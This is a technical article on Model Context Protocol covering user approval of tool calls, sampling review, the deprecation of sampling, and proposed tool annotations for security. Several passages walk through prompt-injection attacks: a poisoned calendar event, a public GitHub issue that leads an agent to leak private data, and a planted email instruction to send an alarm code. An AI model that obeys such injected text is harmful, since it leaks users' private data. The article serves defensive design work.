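To prevent the needless refusals, Yao and colleagues propose a capability that lets a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then let `delete_note` run if the host has declared this, and refuse only when nobody has asked the user. At present, neither side can detect whether the other asks for approval. In its documentation of an application for building and publishing tools, the Spring AI Community writes that the application has "no way to know" whether someone else's server includes an approval step.

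Clients already send their capabilities with every request, so a host could make the declaration for some calls and not for others. Some hosts, such as Crush, would have to do this because they ask for confirmation only when a user is present. MCP's maintainers would also have to define what counts as approval, because a user who chose "always allow" last month has in some sense approved the tool but has not seen today's call.

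The server couldn't check the declaration of approval, just as it can't check the client's name and version. Those are self-reported, and under the Model Context Protocol, servers SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. Host makers would also have a reason to exaggerate, since a declaration would stop servers from refusing calls.

However, a server that uses elicitation already relies on the host to report the user's answer accurately, and the host can send an answer the user never gave. In sample code from AWS, the client requests the deletion of a file named `important-file`, prints the server's question on the screen and immediately sends back `accept` without waiting for a reply. The code is only a demonstration, but a developer who copied it would have a host that appears to support confirmation but accepts these requests automatically.

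A dishonest host would gain little from a false declaration, because it can already send a false `accept`. When both the host and the server are honest, each may still rely on the other to ask the user, and the declaration would prevent that. It would therefore be useful against ordinary mistakes and prompt injections, but not against a dishonest host.

A server that needs evidence of approval has to obtain it without relying on the host. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, propose a way to do this. In their example, a user has discussed business class and coach with a travel agent program, and the model wrongly decides to book business class. With CHEQ, the booking would work as follows:

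1. The agent requests the booking. The airline's server books nothing yet and returns a set of links.
2. The user's browser opens a confirmation page, which the airline or a trusted third party runs, and the user logs in.
3. The page shows the flight, date and price from a record that the airline has signed, so the agent can't alter them.
4. If the user agrees, the confirmation service adds its own signature and sends the record to the airline.
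5. The airline books the flight, and the agent collects the result.

The user can notice the wrong fare in step 3, and the airline has a signed record of the decision. The signature proves that the booking was confirmed from the user's logged-in account, but not that a human confirmed it. Rosenberg and colleagues explicitly leave that question to the login process. An agent that can operate the user's logged-in browser might press the button itself, so the login has to require something the agent doesn't have, such as a fingerprint.

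The draft expired in January 2026 and left the signature format open. It would have needed an MCP extension to pass the links to the user, although the URL mode of elicitation now covers part of that task. The user also needs an account with the confirmation service and has to visit a web page for every confirmation, which is reasonable for a bank transfer but excessive for deleting a note.

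## Human review of server-initiated sampling

When a server needs a language model's output to finish its work, sampling lets it ask the host to run the user's model on a prompt the server supplies. The server doesn't need its own account with a model provider, and the host decides which model runs. But the user pays for the work, and the output goes to the server. *Sampling* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a person be able to review the prompt before the model receives it and the output before the server does.

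### A request to summarise a report

Suppose a server on the user's machine holds a report of 75,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The user asks for the main findings, and the model requests the server's tool `summarise_report`. The server could return the full text, but that would take up a lot of space in the conversation, so it asks for a summary instead. Under the July 2026 revision, the exchange runs as follows:

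1. The client sends `tools/call` for `summarise_report`.
2. The server returns an `input_required` result, which contains a `sampling/createMessage` request with the text of the report.
3. The host shows the request to the user, who can allow, edit or refuse it.
4. The host runs the model on the approved prompt.
5. The host shows the summary to the user, who can again allow, edit or refuse it.
6. The client repeats the original call with the summary attached, and the server finishes its work.

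Steps 3 and 5 are the two review points, and both are recommendations. The request has several parts, and the host has different freedom with each:

| Part | In the example | What the host may do |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | the report and an instruction to summarise it | let the user edit them |
| `systemPrompt` | "You summarise technical reports." | change or ignore it without telling the server |
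| `modelPreferences` | a cheap model | make the final choice of model |
| `maxTokens` | 500 | it must respect this limit |
| `includeContext` | `none` | change or ignore it without telling the server |
| `temperature`, `stopSequences`, `metadata` | low randomness | change or ignore them |

The server gives its model preferences as three numbers between 0 and 1, which rate how much low cost, speed and intelligence matter. It can also suggest models by name, such as "claude-3-sonnet". The server can't check which models the user has, so a host without any Claude models may choose a comparable Gemini model.

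The response to a sampling request includes the name of the model that wrote it and the reason it stopped. It doesn't show whether the host dropped the system prompt or the user rewrote a sentence, so a server developer who receives a poor summary can't be sure the model caused the problem.

### What the two reviews protect

The Model Context Protocol has recommended since its first revision, in 2024, that a human be able to deny sampling requests. The current page adds that applications SHOULD make requests easy to review, let users view and edit prompts before sending them, and present the model's responses for review before delivering them to the server.

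Reviewing the prompt lets the user protect their data from the model's provider. In the example, the report is on the user's machine, and the sampling request would send it to the provider. A user who notices this can refuse the request or first delete a confidential chapter from the prompt. Reviewing the prompt doesn't hide the report from the server, which already has it.

Reviewing a request before it reaches the model also protects the user's money. At an invented price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, reading a 100,000-token report would cost 30 cents, while writing a 500-token summary would cost less than one cent. The host must respect `maxTokens`, but this caps only the length of the answer, which accounts for under 3% of the cost in this example. A useful confirmation prompt would therefore also show the size of the input. The Model Context Protocol specification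 also recommends that clients limit how often servers can make sampling requests.

The second review, of the model's answer, lets the user control what the server receives. If the model was given only the report, its summary contains little that the server doesn't already have. The review matters more when the model was also given something from the user's conversation or from another server.

The `includeContext` field lets a server ask the host to add context from connected servers to the prompt. Its value can be `none` (the default), `thisServer` for context from the requesting server, or `allServers` for context from every connected server. With `allServers`, a summary of a report might draw on the user's calendar or email. The maintainers say a host may override the field and limit the response if it finds that respecting the field would share sensitive information with the server.

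Chafik (see below) thought the field was ambiguous and that this made sampling hard to implement fully. The November 2025 revision discouraged the two broader values and allowed servers to use them only with clients that declare support. Both values are now formally deprecated, and the maintainers will remove them no later than sampling itself.

A person can't realistically review every word of a long prompt. At 250 words a minute, reading the report would take five hours, and the purpose of the summary was to avoid reading it. The host can make review more practical by showing which server sent the request, which document would be sent, how long it is, which model would process it and whether any other context would be included. The user can make a sensible decision from those facts, but won't learn from them about an instruction hidden on page 90.

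The answer is much easier to check, since 500 tokens take about a minute and a half to read. But by then the provider has the report and the user has paid for the model's work. Rejecting the answer only keeps it from the server.

### Sampling with tools

Until November 2025, a sampling request could only ask the model for content such as text. A server that needed the model to use tools had to describe them in the prompt and work out from the reply which one the model had chosen. *Sampling With Tools* (Chafik, 2025), a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) for MCP, proposed adding tool definitions to the request. Its aim was to let servers run their own agentic loops "using the client's tokens (still under the user supervision)". In an agentic loop, a model repeatedly chooses a tool and reads the result.

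The report server could use this to avoid sending all 100,000 tokens at once. It sends the model a table of contents and the definition of a tool called `read_chapter`. The model replies with a call to `read_chapter` for chapter 2, which the host passes to the server. The server fetches the chapter and makes a new sampling request containing the earlier messages and the chapter's text. These steps repeat until the model has enough text to write the summary.

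A user who approves the first request has seen only a table of contents. Later requests contain text the user hasn't seen, and their number depends on the model's output. If the host treats the first approval as permission for the whole loop, the user has approved an unknown number of model turns and an unknown amount of data.

The cost is unknown too, because the server resends the accumulated messages at every turn. Suppose the report has ten chapters of 10,000 tokens each and the model reads one chapter at a time. Ignoring the table of contents, after *n* chapters it has processed

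10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 5,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1) tokens.

For two chapters, this is 30,000 tokens, or 9 cents at the invented price. For all ten, it is 550,000 tokens, or $1.65, which is over five times the cost of sending the report once. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but Chafik left support for such caching to a later proposal. The model can also request several chapters in one turn, which reduces the repetition.

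The current sampling page shows how a host could supervise the loop. In its example, the model needs the weather in Paris and London. The user approves the initial request, the model's two tool calls together, the continuation with the results, and the final answer, for a total of four approvals over two model turns. Under the same procedure, a summary that requires reading ten chapters one at a time would take 11 turns and 22 approvals, and people tend to read prompts less carefully as the number grows.

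The host might do better to ask the user once, with limits such as "up to five turns and 50 cents, using only this report", and ask again if the loop reaches a limit. MCP has no field for such a budget, but the host can enforce it because every model turn passes through the host. The maintainers recommend that both clients and servers limit the number of iterations. A server can also forbid tools on the last turn so that the model has to write a final answer.

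The server runs the tools in a sampling request, such as `read_chapter`, itself, without the `tools/call` message that a client sends to run an ordinary MCP tool. The host can withhold the model's request to use a tool, but it can't stop the server from running the same code anyway. Reviewing these tool calls can therefore keep private information in their arguments, such as a city or a name, from reaching the server, but it can't prevent the tool's effects.

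The tool definitions in a sampling request apply only to that request and need not match the tools that the server has registered with the host. If a user has disabled `delete_note` in the host's settings, that setting alone wouldn't stop the server from offering the model a tool of the same name through sampling. A careful host would show the user the names of the tools in the request.

Chafik also considered letting the host add tools from other servers to the loop, with the user selecting them during approval. This wouldn't require changing MCP, but it would make a careless approval more harmful. In Chafik's example, a user who allows a Gmail tool by mistake gives the requesting server access to private emails through the model's answers.

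### Which hosts support sampling

Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, has entries for 113 applications. It lists 17 of them (15%) as supporting sampling, two only partially. The 17 include VS Code, Goose, Amp and the API testing program Postman. Claude Code, Claude Desktop, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are listed without sampling support. Contributors update the entries by hand, so some may be out of date.

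The entries describe features but contain little about approval. AIQL TUUI, an open-source desktop chat application, lets users modify the sampling parameters, but its entry doesn't mention whether it asks for approval before each request.

VS Code added sampling in June 2025. In *The Complete MCP Experience*, Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt (2025) explain that servers can use the user's existing model subscription. The user chooses from a list which models a server may use, which gives some control over cost and over which companies receive the data. Because this choice is made per server, it doesn't replace reviewing a particular prompt. Kirschner and colleagues write that users keep control over "security, privacy, and costs", but they don't describe a review of individual requests or answers.

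In *MCP Sampling Support*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user pointed out that VS Code already supported sampling and asked for tools that could run prompts internally.

A server can use sampling only if the host supports it, and a host can offer it to some servers but not others. A developer who wants a tool to work everywhere must provide another way to produce the summary, such as returning the report to the user's model as an ordinary tool result.

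### The July 2026 revision

Servers now send sampling requests in a call's result, as they do with questions for the user, so the user can take an hour to decide without holding a connection open. Under the older method, a load balancer might close the connection before the user answered. The Model Context Protocol maintainers warned of this in a proposal they accepted before the July release, because a person's delay "may be unbounded".

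Under the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients SHOULD return an error with the code −1 when the user rejects a request. The newer revision lets the client decline by not repeating the call, so the server can't distinguish a user who refused from one who closed their laptop. The host should still tell the model that the tool didn't finish, because the model may otherwise continue as if it had.

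Host developers can keep much of their existing code. The Model Context Protocol maintainers removed the separate sampling method from the Python SDK but kept the request format, and requests still reach the same client function. A review screen attached to that function should therefore continue to work.

The documentation for the two main SDKs differs on support for sampling under the new July revision. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots*, the Python guide, says that sampling works on every protocol version the SDK supports. The TypeScript guide, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, says only that it will keep working on connections that use the 2025 revisions. The specification allows sampling under the July revision, so the Python description matches it more closely.

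### Why the maintainers deprecated it

Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, proposed phasing out three features in April 2026, and the July revision adopted the proposal. Van Gent gives these reasons for including sampling:

- It is complex to implement correctly, because a host needs human approval, a way to select models, security precautions and support for tool loops.
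- Few clients support it, although it has been available since November 2024.
- Servers can call model providers directly, which gives them full control over the model and its settings and lets them receive the output as the model writes it.

Van Gent also argues that letting a server send prompts to the user's model and receive the output creates opportunities for prompt injection and data theft.

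Low adoption is a weaker reason than it appears, because the maintainers kept elicitation even though only 16 applications in the same community list support it. Elicitation is newer, though, and Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support it. It is also harder to replace than sampling, because a server with internet access can call a model provider directly but usually has no other way to reach the user. The third reason therefore probably best explains why the maintainers treated the two features differently.

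The first reason partly concerns human oversight, because Van Gent lists approval among the requirements that made sampling hard to implement and so kept it rare. If approval is hard for host developers to build, it can contribute to the removal of sampling, after which servers may do the same work without approval. The proposal doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from approval, though, and a host that already has an approval prompt for tools could reuse part of it.

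According to the Model Context Protocol registry of deprecated features, the maintainers may remove sampling from the first revision they release on or after 28 July 2027. Even after removal, a client and server that both support an older revision could still use sampling under that revision. In the meantime, new implementations SHOULD NOT adopt sampling, and existing ones SHOULD move to provider APIs.

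The twelve-month minimum is new. The Model Context Protocol maintainers added message batching in March 2025 and removed it in June without deprecating it first. Van Gent rejected removing sampling immediately because some people still use it. Moving it to an optional extension would also have required complicated changes to existing development kits.

### When servers call a model provider directly

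After the change, `summarise_report` can send the report straight to a model provider and return the summary. The host sees one ordinary tool call:

| | Sampling | Direct call by the server |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | the host and its user | the server's developer or operator |
| Who receives the report | the provider of the user's model | the provider that the server uses |
| Who pays | the user | whoever owns the server's API key |
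| Chance to review the prompt and answer | yes, if the host offers it | none through the host |

The server loses access to the user's model. It can't use the user's subscription through the host or obtain an answer that draws on context from other servers. Host developers no longer have to build a review screen for prompts that are too long for most people to read. Nothing changes for users of the many hosts that never supported sampling.

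The loss is greater for someone who chose a model for privacy. For example, the terminal application oterm runs models through Ollama, which can keep them on the user's machine, and the community list shows oterm as supporting sampling. With sampling, the report could stay on that machine. If the server calls an outside provider instead, the report leaves the machine, and the user may never be asked about it. Similarly, a company that allows only certain models can no longer enforce that choice through the host.

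The user may not save any money either. A remote server's operator can pay for the model and include the cost in a subscription, but a local server's developer can't safely put a private API key in a program that anyone can download. The user will probably have to supply a key, and will then pay for each summary without seeing a confirmation prompt from the host. A spending limit on the key would cap the total but wouldn't show the user what each call sends.

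Van Gent calls the effect of deprecation on security a "net positive". This is convincing for the host, because servers have one less way to influence its model and obtain its output. The benefit is less clear for the user's documents, because the model call still happens and the user has less influence over where the text goes. Even with sampling, however, a server with internet access could send them to any provider, because the review covered only requests that the server routed through the host.

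Developers can leave the user some control. For a single summary, the server can return the report, or the relevant chapters, and let the user's model summarise it in the conversation. This uses more of the context window, but the report goes only to a model the user has chosen. If the server has to call a provider itself, it can first ask the user through elicitation, naming the provider and the document. The host can't verify that the server will send only that document, so this protects the user only if the server is honest.

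The host also still asks the user to approve the `summarise_report` call, but the prompt does not show the second transfer, which sends the report to the provider. The developer should therefore name the provider in the tool's description and set `openWorldHint` to true. Even then, a host that skips the prompt for every read-only tool would run the call without asking, and the provider would have the report before the user saw the summary.

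## Risks that arise from combining tools, and proposals for new annotations

An annotation describes one tool, but data theft can involve several tools that each work as described. For example, `search_emails` searches the user's mailbox and changes nothing, so its developer correctly marks it as read-only. If the host also offers `send_email`, a prompt injection in one message can make the model find a bank statement and email it to the attacker. In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers write that the same search tool "isn't safe or dangerous on its own", because the risk depends on which other tools the model has.

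### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. When a model has all three, an attacker whose text reaches the model can make it read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

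The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The model read the event through an MCP calendar server and also had a tool that could run code on the user's machine. The maintainers consider the code tool decisive because it would be just as dangerous if it were built into the host. MCP makes such combinations more likely because users routinely connect several servers at once.

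The tools of a single server can also be enough for an attack. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub's MCP server. The attacker opens an issue in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both reads the issue, looks up the information and posts it as a public comment.

The table shows which parts of the trifecta some typical tools supply:

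| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes`, for notes only the user writes | yes | no | no |
| `search_emails` | yes | yes | no |
| `web_search` | no | yes | through the search query |
| `send_email` | no | no | yes |
| `run_command`, with network access | yes | yes | yes |

MCP's current hints cover this combination of risks poorly. No hint indicates that a tool can read private data, so a calculator and a mailbox search can have identical annotations. `openWorldHint` has to cover both reading text from strangers and sending them the user's data, which are different risks.

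A read-only tool can leak data through its arguments, so a host cannot separate the two by treating read-only tools as unable to send data out. For example, a malicious web page could contain instructions for the model to fetch a second page from the attacker's site and put the user's account number in the address. The attacker could then find the number in the site's logs. Microsoft therefore suggests running a read-only, open-world tool without approval only if all its arguments are public.

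### Marking a session

A host can check for the combination while the model works. A comment on Willison's newsletter, which the Model Context Protocol maintainers quote, proposes treating a session as "tainted" once it contains untrusted content. The host would then block any action that could send data out, or ask the user first.

A session here means one conversation with the model. The protocol itself has had no sessions since July 2026, so the host must store the mark. Using only the existing hints, the rule could work as follows:

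1. A new conversation starts unmarked.
2. Before each call, the host fills in MCP's default for a missing `openWorldHint`. If the tool is open-world and the session is marked, the host asks for approval.
3. When an open-world tool returns a result, the host marks the session before the model reads the result.
4. The mark stays for as long as the outside text can influence the model, which usually means until the conversation ends.

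Suppose the user types "find the plumber's email, check my notes for a free afternoon and reply". The developer of the `search_emails` tool has set `openWorldHint` to true because anyone can send the user an email.

| Call | Open-world? | Marked before the call? | What the host does | Marked afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | yes | no | runs it | yes |
| `search_notes` | no | yes | runs it | yes |
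| `send_email` | yes | yes | asks | yes |

If the plumber's email contains a hidden instruction to include the note with the alarm code, the model may obey it, since the rule doesn't make the model better at resisting injection. But the host asks the user before sending, and the confirmation prompt can show the reply and warn that the model has read outside content. If the session rule outranks stored permissions, the host asks even when the user has already chosen "always allow" for `send_email`.

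### Too many prompts, and too few

The same prompt appears even if the plumber's email is harmless. An assistant that mainly answers email would have to ask the user before every reply, because it has to read a message before answering it.

The rule is even more annoying for research. If the model runs ten web searches in a new conversation, the first marks the session and the other nine need approval, although the session contains nothing private. The maintainers' post mentions a rule that avoids this by blocking open-world tools only in sessions that have accessed private data. A host that combined both conditions would require approval only when all three parts of the trifecta were present, but it would need a label for private data, which MCP lacks.

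When a tool has no `openWorldHint`, a host that follows MCP's defaults assumes the hint is true, which causes extra prompts. A host that assumes it is false can miss cases the rule should catch. For example, if `search_emails` has no annotations, such a host doesn't mark the session after reading the email, and it sends the alarm code without asking the user.

The rule can also fail when the annotations are complete. Under OpenAI's definition, a bounded private account is not open-world, so an honest developer could set the hint to false for a mailbox, and the session would again stay unmarked.

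The session rule also covers only tools that send data out. If the injected text contains an instruction to delete the user's notes, the rule doesn't block the call to `delete_note`, because that tool is closed-world. The host needs a separate rule for destructive tools.

### Two colours

Tim Kellogg's scheme, as summarised by Willison (2025) in *MCP Colors*, covers both kinds of damage with two labels. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can take a critical action that an attacker should never be able to trigger. Some tools are neither. The agent should avoid mixing red and blue tools.

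In the plumber example, `search_emails` is red, and `send_email` and `delete_note` are blue. Once the model has read the email, the host would stop both the reply and any deletion. Ten web searches would cause no prompts if the user labels `web_search` only as red.

The colours don't indicate whether the session contains private data, so the host would also stop an email that had nothing confidential to leak. But two questions are easier to answer consistently than three for someone who has to label every tool by hand. Kellogg had about 200 tools to label, so he listed them in a spreadsheet and had a language model apply his criteria.

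The colours can go in `_meta`, a field where MCP lets developers store extra data. The person configuring the agent assigns them, so the scheme relies on that person's judgment rather than a server's annotations. If a model does the labelling, the scheme also relies on the model's judgment. Willison's summary gives no error rate for Kellogg's 200 tools.

### Labels on the data

A label on `search_emails` has to cover every message in the mailbox, from a colleague's lunch invitation to a stranger's advertisement. Labels on results can be more precise, because the server attaches them after the search and can base them on the messages it found.

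Microsoft has built prototypes of this approach with GitHub, using information-flow control. Each piece of data gets a label for integrity, such as trusted or untrusted, and one for confidentiality, such as public or a list of people who may read it. The host carries these labels forward as the model works and checks them before each tool call.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer two emails. Priya's email contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco's email asks about sales, but Marco isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, only people who could read both emails may receive what it writes without a review:

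{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the host won't send him the reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the host could send it. The check also catches ordinary mistakes by the model when no attacker is involved.

But the same calculation would stop a harmless reply to Priya, because she isn't in {Alex} either. The host can't detect that the model used only Priya's email to write the reply. Microsoft addresses this by labeling smaller pieces of data and keeping sensitive or untrusted text in variables that the main model can't read directly. A second, isolated model extracts what the task needs.

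For the GitHub attack, the prototype labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds can't post to a public repository, while one that has read only one kind can work without interruption. Treating private repositories as trusted makes this practical, but the prototype then misses instructions that an employee plants in them or copies in from a customer's email.

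Microsoft describes the checks as deterministic because a program applies fixed rules that a prompt injection can't override. This guarantee holds only where the labels are correct. IBM Research notes that information-flow systems typically rely on labels that people assign by hand. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that computes its labels, and choose or write a policy.

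Support for the technique in GitHub Copilot CLI is experimental and covers only some of the tools on GitHub's own server. Microsoft also offers it as an experimental feature called FIDES in its Agent Framework, a library for building agents.

### The trust and sensitivity proposal

SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal from GitHub and OpenAI, would add labels for tool results to MCP. According to gyorgy's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the proposal's fields include a sensitivity level (low, medium or high), a private marker, a warning of malicious activity and the data's source. The proposal also applies `openWorldHint` to results.

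The proposal has three rules for carrying labels forward, which Algis Dumbris, in *MCP Tool Annotations*, summarises:

- Sensitivity can rise during a session but never falls, so the new level is the higher of the old level and the result's level.
- A true-or-false label becomes true for the session once any result carries it.
- Attributions accumulate.

Suppose a session reads a low-sensitivity note marked as private, then a medium-sensitivity email from an outside sender. The session now has medium sensitivity, is private, contains outside content and lists both sources. Before the next `send_email` call, a host could ask for approval and name the note and the email in the prompt. The user would then see some of the history that is missing from a prompt with only the tool's arguments.

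Search results can carry a separate label for each item, and requests can carry labels too, so that a server also receives information about the data. But even with separate labels, if the model has read ten messages together and the host can't determine which ones influenced the next call, the host must assume that all of them did.

A developer has begun a Python library for the proposal. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 lists a policy engine, rules for carrying labels forward and a demonstration server for a clinic with eight annotated tools. The categories of sensitive data include health records, financial data and passwords. The code and its tests show that the design can run, but not how often real servers would label data correctly.

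### Checks before a call

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) addresses the problem seen with `run_sql`, where one label has to cover every kind of call. Its example is `manage_files`, which counts as destructive even when its `action` argument is "read". SamMorrowDrums is Sam Morrow of GitHub, who also co-wrote SEP-1913.

The proposal adds a request called `tools/resolve`:

1. The model requests `manage_files` with the action "read".
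2. The client sends the tool's name and these arguments to the server in a `tools/resolve` request.
3. The server returns the tool's definition with annotations for this particular call, here read-only and not destructive.
4. The host runs the call without a prompt. If the action had been "delete", the host would have asked.

The request returns the whole definition because a reviewer, findleyr, wanted to avoid a separate preliminary check for each kind of information. Later versions could add the cost of a call or the permissions it needs. Morrow wants the permissions included for GitHub, where reading a public repository needs much less access than reading a private one.

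Another reviewer, connor4312, generally liked the idea but asked what a client should do if the returned definition has a different argument schema, which could invalidate the arguments the client had just sent. A host that wasn't going to ask the user for confirmation can skip the extra request, since the ordinary annotations already describe the worst case.

The design can leak private data, because step 2 sends the server the arguments before the user has approved anything. If the model has put a customer list in the arguments, a dishonest server receives the list before the user sees the prompt. This hardly matters for a file deletion, since the server already has the file. A host could avoid the leak by resolving calls only to servers it already trusts, or only in sessions that contain no private data.

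### The smaller proposals

Dumbris also describes three hints from a community discussion in March 2026, which was framed around the lethal trifecta:

- `sensitiveHint` would indicate that a tool accesses or returns sensitive data, such as passwords or financial records. A host could use it to record that a session contains private data.
- `egressHint` would indicate that a tool can send data out, for instance by email or upload. `openWorldHint` would no longer have to cover both directions.
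- `reversibleHint` would separate moving a note to a trash folder from deleting it permanently. A host could run the first without a prompt and ask before the second.

With the first two, a host could ask for confirmation only before calls to an egress tool in a session that holds both sensitive data and outside content. The ten web searches would run without interruption, while the reply to the plumber would still need approval if the tool for searching notes or email were marked as sensitive. But if developers don't count a read-only tool such as web fetch as egress, the host wouldn't ask for confirmation before the attack that hides an account number in a web address.

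The maintainers' post lists three more proposals, each for a single hint. Their names suggest that `secretHint` would let a host hide passwords and keys on the screen and in its logs, and that `unsafeOutputHint` would make a host check a tool's output or mark the session. `trustedHint` would presumably let a host relax some of its checks, which is hard to justify if the server supplies the hint about itself.

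SEP-1984 proposes a comprehensive set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft that it was not clear to him "exactly how a client would behave differently".

### Hint or contract

Hefner's comment became the first of five questions that the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest for judging proposals:

1. What would a client do differently because of the annotation?
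2. Does the annotation have to come from a trusted source to be useful?
3. Could developers put it in `_meta` instead?
4. Does it help a host reason about combinations of tools?
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

With SEP-1862, the host would stop asking for confirmation before harmless calls, but skipping a prompt makes sense only if the host trusts the server. The sensitive and egress hints are useful for identifying risky combinations of tools, while `reversibleHint` helps little with this.

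The third question implies that ideas can be tested without changing the protocol. Kellogg's colours and Microsoft's labels can both already be sent in `_meta`, but a host ignores fields it doesn't recognise. A company that controls both the host and the servers can use such labels immediately, though they would have no effect in someone else's chat application.

The fifth question matters most for security. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong, whereas a contract has to be true. The maintainers want contracts to be in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. "Show a warning if this data is sensitive" works as a hint, because a missed label leads to only one missed warning. "Private data never leaves the company" is a contract, and if a host enforces it through labels from servers, one wrong label is enough to break it.

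SEP-1913's labels can serve as hints for deciding when to ask the user for confirmation or as part of a guarantee, but a company that wants a guarantee also has to block the outward connection or withhold access to the data. Microsoft's prototype comes closer to a guarantee because the host enforces the rule and GitHub's server can determine with certainty whether a repository is public. The same mechanism is less reliable with a mail server that has to infer whether a message is confidential, because the label may be wrong.

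### Whether more labels add any trust

gyorgy objects that neither SEP-1862 nor SEP-1913 changes whom the host has to believe. A server that lies in its list of tools can also lie in reply to `tools/resolve`, or attach a false sensitivity level to its data. The proposals let honest servers express more, but they don't expose dishonest ones.

This is correct for a malicious server. Such a server doesn't need a separate tool for sending data out, because it receives the arguments of every call to its tools. If the model passes the alarm code to a stranger's recipe search, the stranger has the code, whatever the tool's `egressHint` is. A host should therefore treat every untrusted server as both a source of untrusted content and a way for data to leave, which it can do without annotations.

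In the GitHub attack, however, the server was honest and the attacker had only written an issue. Similarly, a stranger can attack a user by sending an email that is read through an honest mail server. Accurate labels from such servers can help a host recognise the dangerous combination, and the attacker can't change them. Much of the benefit of the new proposals comes from these cases.

The usual reply to gyorgy's objection is that a policy engine can combine labels with other evidence. Microsoft's method for tools that return unlabelled data is to treat the results of open-world tools as untrusted and the results of tools that require a login as private. The host can often observe the login, so a server can't easily hide that sign of private data by omitting a label.

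A second source also reduces honest errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that among tools that can send data out, 5% are labeled as unable to and a separate classifier misses 10%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, a host that skips the prompt only when both sources indicate that a tool can't send data out would miss 0.5% of these tools. The share would be much higher if both sources relied on the same misleading descriptions.

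Stacklok (2026), a company that sells software for managing MCP servers, proposes a registry as the second source. Its staff would compare a server's annotations with the source code before listing it, and customers could then base rules on the checked annotations. Servers from elsewhere would get the cautious defaults. The post calls this the "natural next step" but later describes the annotations in Stacklok's registry as already verified, so it is unclear how much checking the company was doing at the time. A thorough check would also work against dishonest servers.

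### What the Interest Group has decided

The Tool Annotations Interest Group has published no decision for or against any of these proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, limits the group to making recommendations. It names Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, who wrote SEP-1913, as facilitators, and lists six other members. A copy from July still listed the meeting time and frequency as "TBD".

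The charter lists five open questions: whether annotations should be able to change between calls, whether more fixed annotations are worth standardising, whether results should carry annotations, how annotations should relate to security and human approval, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a large vocabulary. Almost every proposal above depends on the answer to at least one of them.

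The group's public code repository, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), shows little activity. In June it had an almost empty introductory page and two open issues. The members may have made more progress in discussions on the chat service Discord.

The proposals were at different stages when the maintainers last published their status:

| Proposal | Last published status |
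|---|---|
| Trust and sensitivity (SEP-1913) | draft, July 2026 |
| Governance and user interface (SEP-1984) | draft, July 2026 |
| Checks before a call (SEP-1862) | draft, July 2026 |
| `secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint`, `trustedHint` | proposal, March 2026 |
| `sensitiveHint` for tools, `egressHint`, `reversibleHint` | community discussion, March 2026 |

The charter also lists SEP-2417, a draft on model preferences for tools. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index of SEPs showed none of the annotation proposals as accepted or final.

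Even if the Interest Group recommended a new hint, the proposal would still need a sponsor under the Model Context Protocol's rules for SEPs. The sponsor must be a working group or, exceptionally, the Core Maintainers. An interest group can help define the problem or start a working group that sponsors the proposal. The proposal then needs a working prototype and the votes of more than half of the Core Maintainers.

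A proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days, and the maintainers close it without rejecting it. The three single-hint proposals had no sponsor in March, so they would have passed that limit by late November unless someone had sponsored them. Their authors could still revive them by finding a sponsor.
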